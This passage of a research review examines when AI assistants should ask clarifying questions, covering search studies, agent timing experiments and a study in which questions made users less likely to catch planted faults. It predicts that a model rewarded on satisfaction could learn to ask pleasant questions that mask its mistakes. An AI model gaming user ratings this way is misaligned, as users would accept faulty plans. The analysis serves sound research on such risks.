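Poor questions went with lower satisfaction, and a poor start seems to have done more damage than a poor finish. Good questions only brought satisfaction back to where it was without any. Yet people were far more likely to call the search helpful when it included good questions, so the case for asking depends on which rating one looks at. (Individual ratings varied by more than a point, and one search could count in several rows, so the smaller differences mean little.)

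People also found more relevant pages in searches with good questions (2.8 compared with 1.9), but those searches took 123 seconds instead of 67. Whether one more page is worth another minute depends on the person and the search.

Users were more satisfied and had shorter searches when they were shown a question only if a good one was available than when they were shown one every time, which is the clearest sign of over-asking. Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* that even middling questions did harm, and concluded that people may be better off with none. All of these questions were optional, and users could scroll past them to the results. A chatbot that asks before answering offers no results to scroll to, so a poor question there is probably more annoying.

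People's patience also varies with the task. In *An Empirical Study on Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), people searching for products with a system that worked by asking questions were willing to answer 11 to 21 on average. In the image study by Pranav M R and colleagues, people stopped after three to five questions, though they could have answered 15.

Users also differ in how much they lose when a model guesses. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) mathematically models an assistant that can either infer a person's preferences from related ones or ask about them. Inference is systematically biased, and asking can reduce the bias. For example, suppose 80% of users want one thing and 20% want another. With the first section's numbers, guessing the common preference and asking a perfect question both average 80 points, so a developer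 who looks only at the average would see no reason to prefer either. But the guess gives the majority 100 points and the minority nothing, while the question gives everyone 80.

### Questions that come too late

A good question can still come at the wrong time. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured how quickly the answer to a clarifying question loses value as an agent works. The researchers gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information partway through, at set fractions of the number of steps an agent needs with full instructions. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on a set of short tasks that use software tools.

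| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learned the goal after 10% of the steps did almost as well as one that had known it all along, but an agent that learned it after 30% got only a quarter of the benefit. The researchers conclude that information about the data source keeps its value until about halfway, but learning it after 30% of the steps added just 3 points to the 33% agents scored without it. Each figure is based on between 5 and 28 combinations of task and model, so that could easily be noise. In a set of code repairs, though, even learning a missing constraint after 90% of the steps raised success from 56% to 68%.

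When agents could decide when to ask, they asked late. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less often and waited until the halfway point. The 52% rate isn't enough to justify the researchers' description of GPT-5.2 as an over-asker, because every task in that test lacked some information. Its late timing is the more obvious fault, at least for questions about the goal.

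A simulated user answered these questions, so the results cover the work but not the patience of the person who assigned it. They support asking about the goal at the start. Zheng and colleagues' assistant also asked its questions at the start, and their experiment tracked what people did next.

### An experiment with planted faults

Zheng and colleagues recruited 180 people online and gave each three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, renting a flat in Chicago or planning a night in New York. Half used an assistant that answered straight away, while the other half first answered two clarifying questions.

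Each decision had three parts, and each part had one stated requirement and one open preference. For the smart lock, one part was installation. The lock had to be in place within a week, but the instructions left open whether to fit it oneself or pay someone. The assistant asked only about preferences, and only for two of the three parts. Every question offered two options with a benefit and a drawback for each, much like the choices between approaches that Claude Code most often stops to offer.

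The answers were about 200 words long, with a paragraph for each part. The researchers had prepared the paragraphs in advance to control the mistakes. Each person received one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one requirement. For people who had answered questions, one mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the part it hadn't.

The faulty paragraphs still followed the person's stated preference. For example, someone who had chosen to fit the lock themselves would read a plan for doing so, but the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. The list of requirements stayed on the screen, so anyone could catch the mistake by checking the plan against the list.

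After reading an answer, people could either accept it or mark the paragraphs they wanted changed and write a request to the assistant. The table compares the two groups.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all answers | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty answers | 39% | 52% |
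| Confidence in using the answer as it was (0–100) | 61 | 68 |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered to me (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, read the answers faster and accepted more of them, including more faulty ones. They did not trust the assistant more in general. They rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% thought that answering them took much extra effort, so the usual measures would favor asking.

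### More acceptance, or less checking?

The rise in acceptance sounds worse than it is. Acceptance went up by 15 points for correct answers and 13 for faulty ones, so people became readier to say yes in general and about equally good at telling the two apart. Whether that is harmful depends on how many answers are faulty. Let $f$ be that share, $g$ what a user gains by accepting a correct answer instead of asking for changes, and $h$ what they lose by accepting a faulty one. On these figures, the extra acceptance pays off when

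$$\frac{h}{g}<\frac{15\,(1-f)}{13\,f}$$

Two thirds of the answers in the experiment were faulty, which makes the right-hand side about 0.6. If one answer in ten were faulty, it would be about 10. Accepting more answers would then help on balance unless the harm of missing a fault were more than ten times the benefit of accepting a correct answer. The harm may well be that large for a rental deposit, but it is unlikely to be for a lunch booking.

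Weaker checking explains at most part of the extra acceptance. The assistant that asked nothing had to pick at random between the two options for each preference, so people had good reason to request changes, which clarifying questions are meant to spare them. They brought up a preference after 19% of its answers, compared with 11% in the other group. That difference accounts for 8 of the 14 points by which acceptance rose overall.

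The same problem affects the figure for faulty answers. Someone who missed the two-week delay but asked for a different lock would count as having rejected a faulty answer. A more informative measure is how often people left the faulty paragraph itself alone, which was 57% of the time without questions and 66% with them. People who got questions also named the fault in a request less often (30%, against 38% without questions) and less often said later that they had noticed it (40% against 50%). None of these differences is significant, so they don't establish that questions made people worse at finding faults. All three point in that direction, though, and a larger study might confirm them.

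Better evidence comes from where the faults were.

| What people did with faulty answers | No questions | Fault in a part asked about | Fault in the other part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole answer | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 72% | 59% |
| Named the fault in a request | 38% | 23% | 37% |
| Later said they had noticed it | 50% | 37% | 43% |

The last two columns come from the same people, and the differences between them are significant in every row except the last. After a question about installation, people were less likely to point out that the installation would be late. In the part the assistant hadn't asked about, they accepted and named faults about as often as people who had answered no questions. They had spent less time on the whole answer, but they seem to have checked less well only where a question had come first, so saving some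 of that time may have been harmless. Zheng and colleagues didn't directly test the comparison with people who had answered no questions, and it rests on 90 answers in the group with questions.

Some of these people probably did see the problem. Of those who later said they had noticed a particular fault, 24% had left the paragraph unchanged. But the researchers had explained each fault before asking whether people had noticed it, and after an explanation people can easily believe that they had.

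### Being asked and getting what one asked for

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that asking and answering a question makes a topic feel settled, as it does between people. A user who has just discussed the installation may feel that the assistant has dealt with it, even though they discussed only who would do the work and not when.

The second explanation is that the paragraph matches the user's preference. It opens with the option the user has just chosen, so it looks well thought out, and the user reads on without looking closely. This explanation doesn't require a question, since an assistant that remembered the preference from last month might have the same effect.

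The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting text that fits the user's choice. In the group with questions, the parts the assistant asked about followed the user's choice, while the remaining part followed an option picked at random. Zheng and colleagues think both effects were at work. They point out that people felt less need to double-check the answer as a whole, which a good fit in two paragraphs doesn't obviously explain. This is suggestive at most, since someone who sees two paragraphs match their wishes may well feel less need to check the third. Familiarity could also explain some of the faster reading, because people had already thought about two of the three topics.

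Another group of participants could help show whether people check less because the assistant asked them questions or because its answers were tailored to them. This group would state their preferences on a form before using the assistant, so it could give them the same tailored answers without asking anything. If they checked as little as the people who had answered its questions, the tailoring would be responsible. The distinction matters to developers mainly when they choose a remedy, because an assistant in real use normally asks questions in order to tailor its answers.

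Other features of the experiment limit how far the result extends. Participants did not have to use the lock or live in the flat, and they might have read more carefully if they did, though 143 of the 180 said that they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI. The questions were better than many that real assistants ask, because two researchers picked the best of three candidates for each part. Every fault broke a requirement shown on the screen. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a fault of this kind but only one found a factual error, which people could catch only by opening the sources. Zheng and colleagues left factual errors out of the main study for that reason, so it is unclear whether questions make people less likely to catch them.

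### Satisfaction as a training reward

A developer could train a model to ask clarifying questions by rewarding it when users are satisfied. The search studies suggest that this would discourage irrelevant questions, because people who saw them were less satisfied. But it would do little to discourage mistakes that users don't notice. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the group that was asked questions was more satisfied, even though both groups received the same number of faulty answers. Some of that extra satisfaction was justified because the group's answers suited them better, but the answers didn't comply any better with the requirements.

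When people rated individual answers on a seven-point scale, they rated faulty answers only 0.35 points less useful than correct ones. If the fault was in a part they had been asked about, they rated the answer 0.28 points more useful than if the fault was elsewhere. A model rewarded with these ratings could offset much of the penalty for a mistake by first asking a pleasant question about the same topic. This is a prediction, since Zheng and colleagues didn't train a model, but CollabLLM's engagement score carries a similar risk because it also rewards questions separately from results.

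Satisfaction alone is therefore a poor reward for asking. Zheng and colleagues propose also measuring what users do after an assistant asks questions, including how closely they examine the answer and whether they rely on it when it is wrong. These measures would also work poorly as rewards on their own, because acceptance rises for good and bad answers alike, and a short review may mean either carelessness or a clear answer. They are useful when the evaluator knows which answers are faulty, as in this experiment, and can look at faulty and sound answers separately. A training reward could then depend mainly on whether the user's final plan meets every stated requirement, and less on satisfaction.

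Zheng and colleagues also suggest three changes to assistants, none of which they have tested. The first is to tell the user what the questions did and didn't settle. The assistant might say that it chose self-installation because the user preferred it, that it has checked the delivery date against the deadline, and that the price is an assumption. Only marking installation as "covered" could make matters worse, because it would strengthen the impression that nothing is left to check.

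The second is for the system to check its answer more thoroughly in the parts it asked about, where users are least likely to catch a mistake. This looks like the easiest of the three for faults like those in the experiment, because a second model could compare the plan with the list of requirements without taking the user's time.

The third is to ask another question after the answer, to make the user review it. For example, the assistant could ask them to compare the proposed schedule with their deadline before they accept it. Earlier research that Zheng and colleagues cite found that such questions can reduce people's reliance on bad advice, but that people like them less. An assistant trained only to satisfy its users would probably learn not to ask them. The questions also take effort, so Zheng and colleagues would keep them for the parts of an answer where a second look is worth that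 effort.
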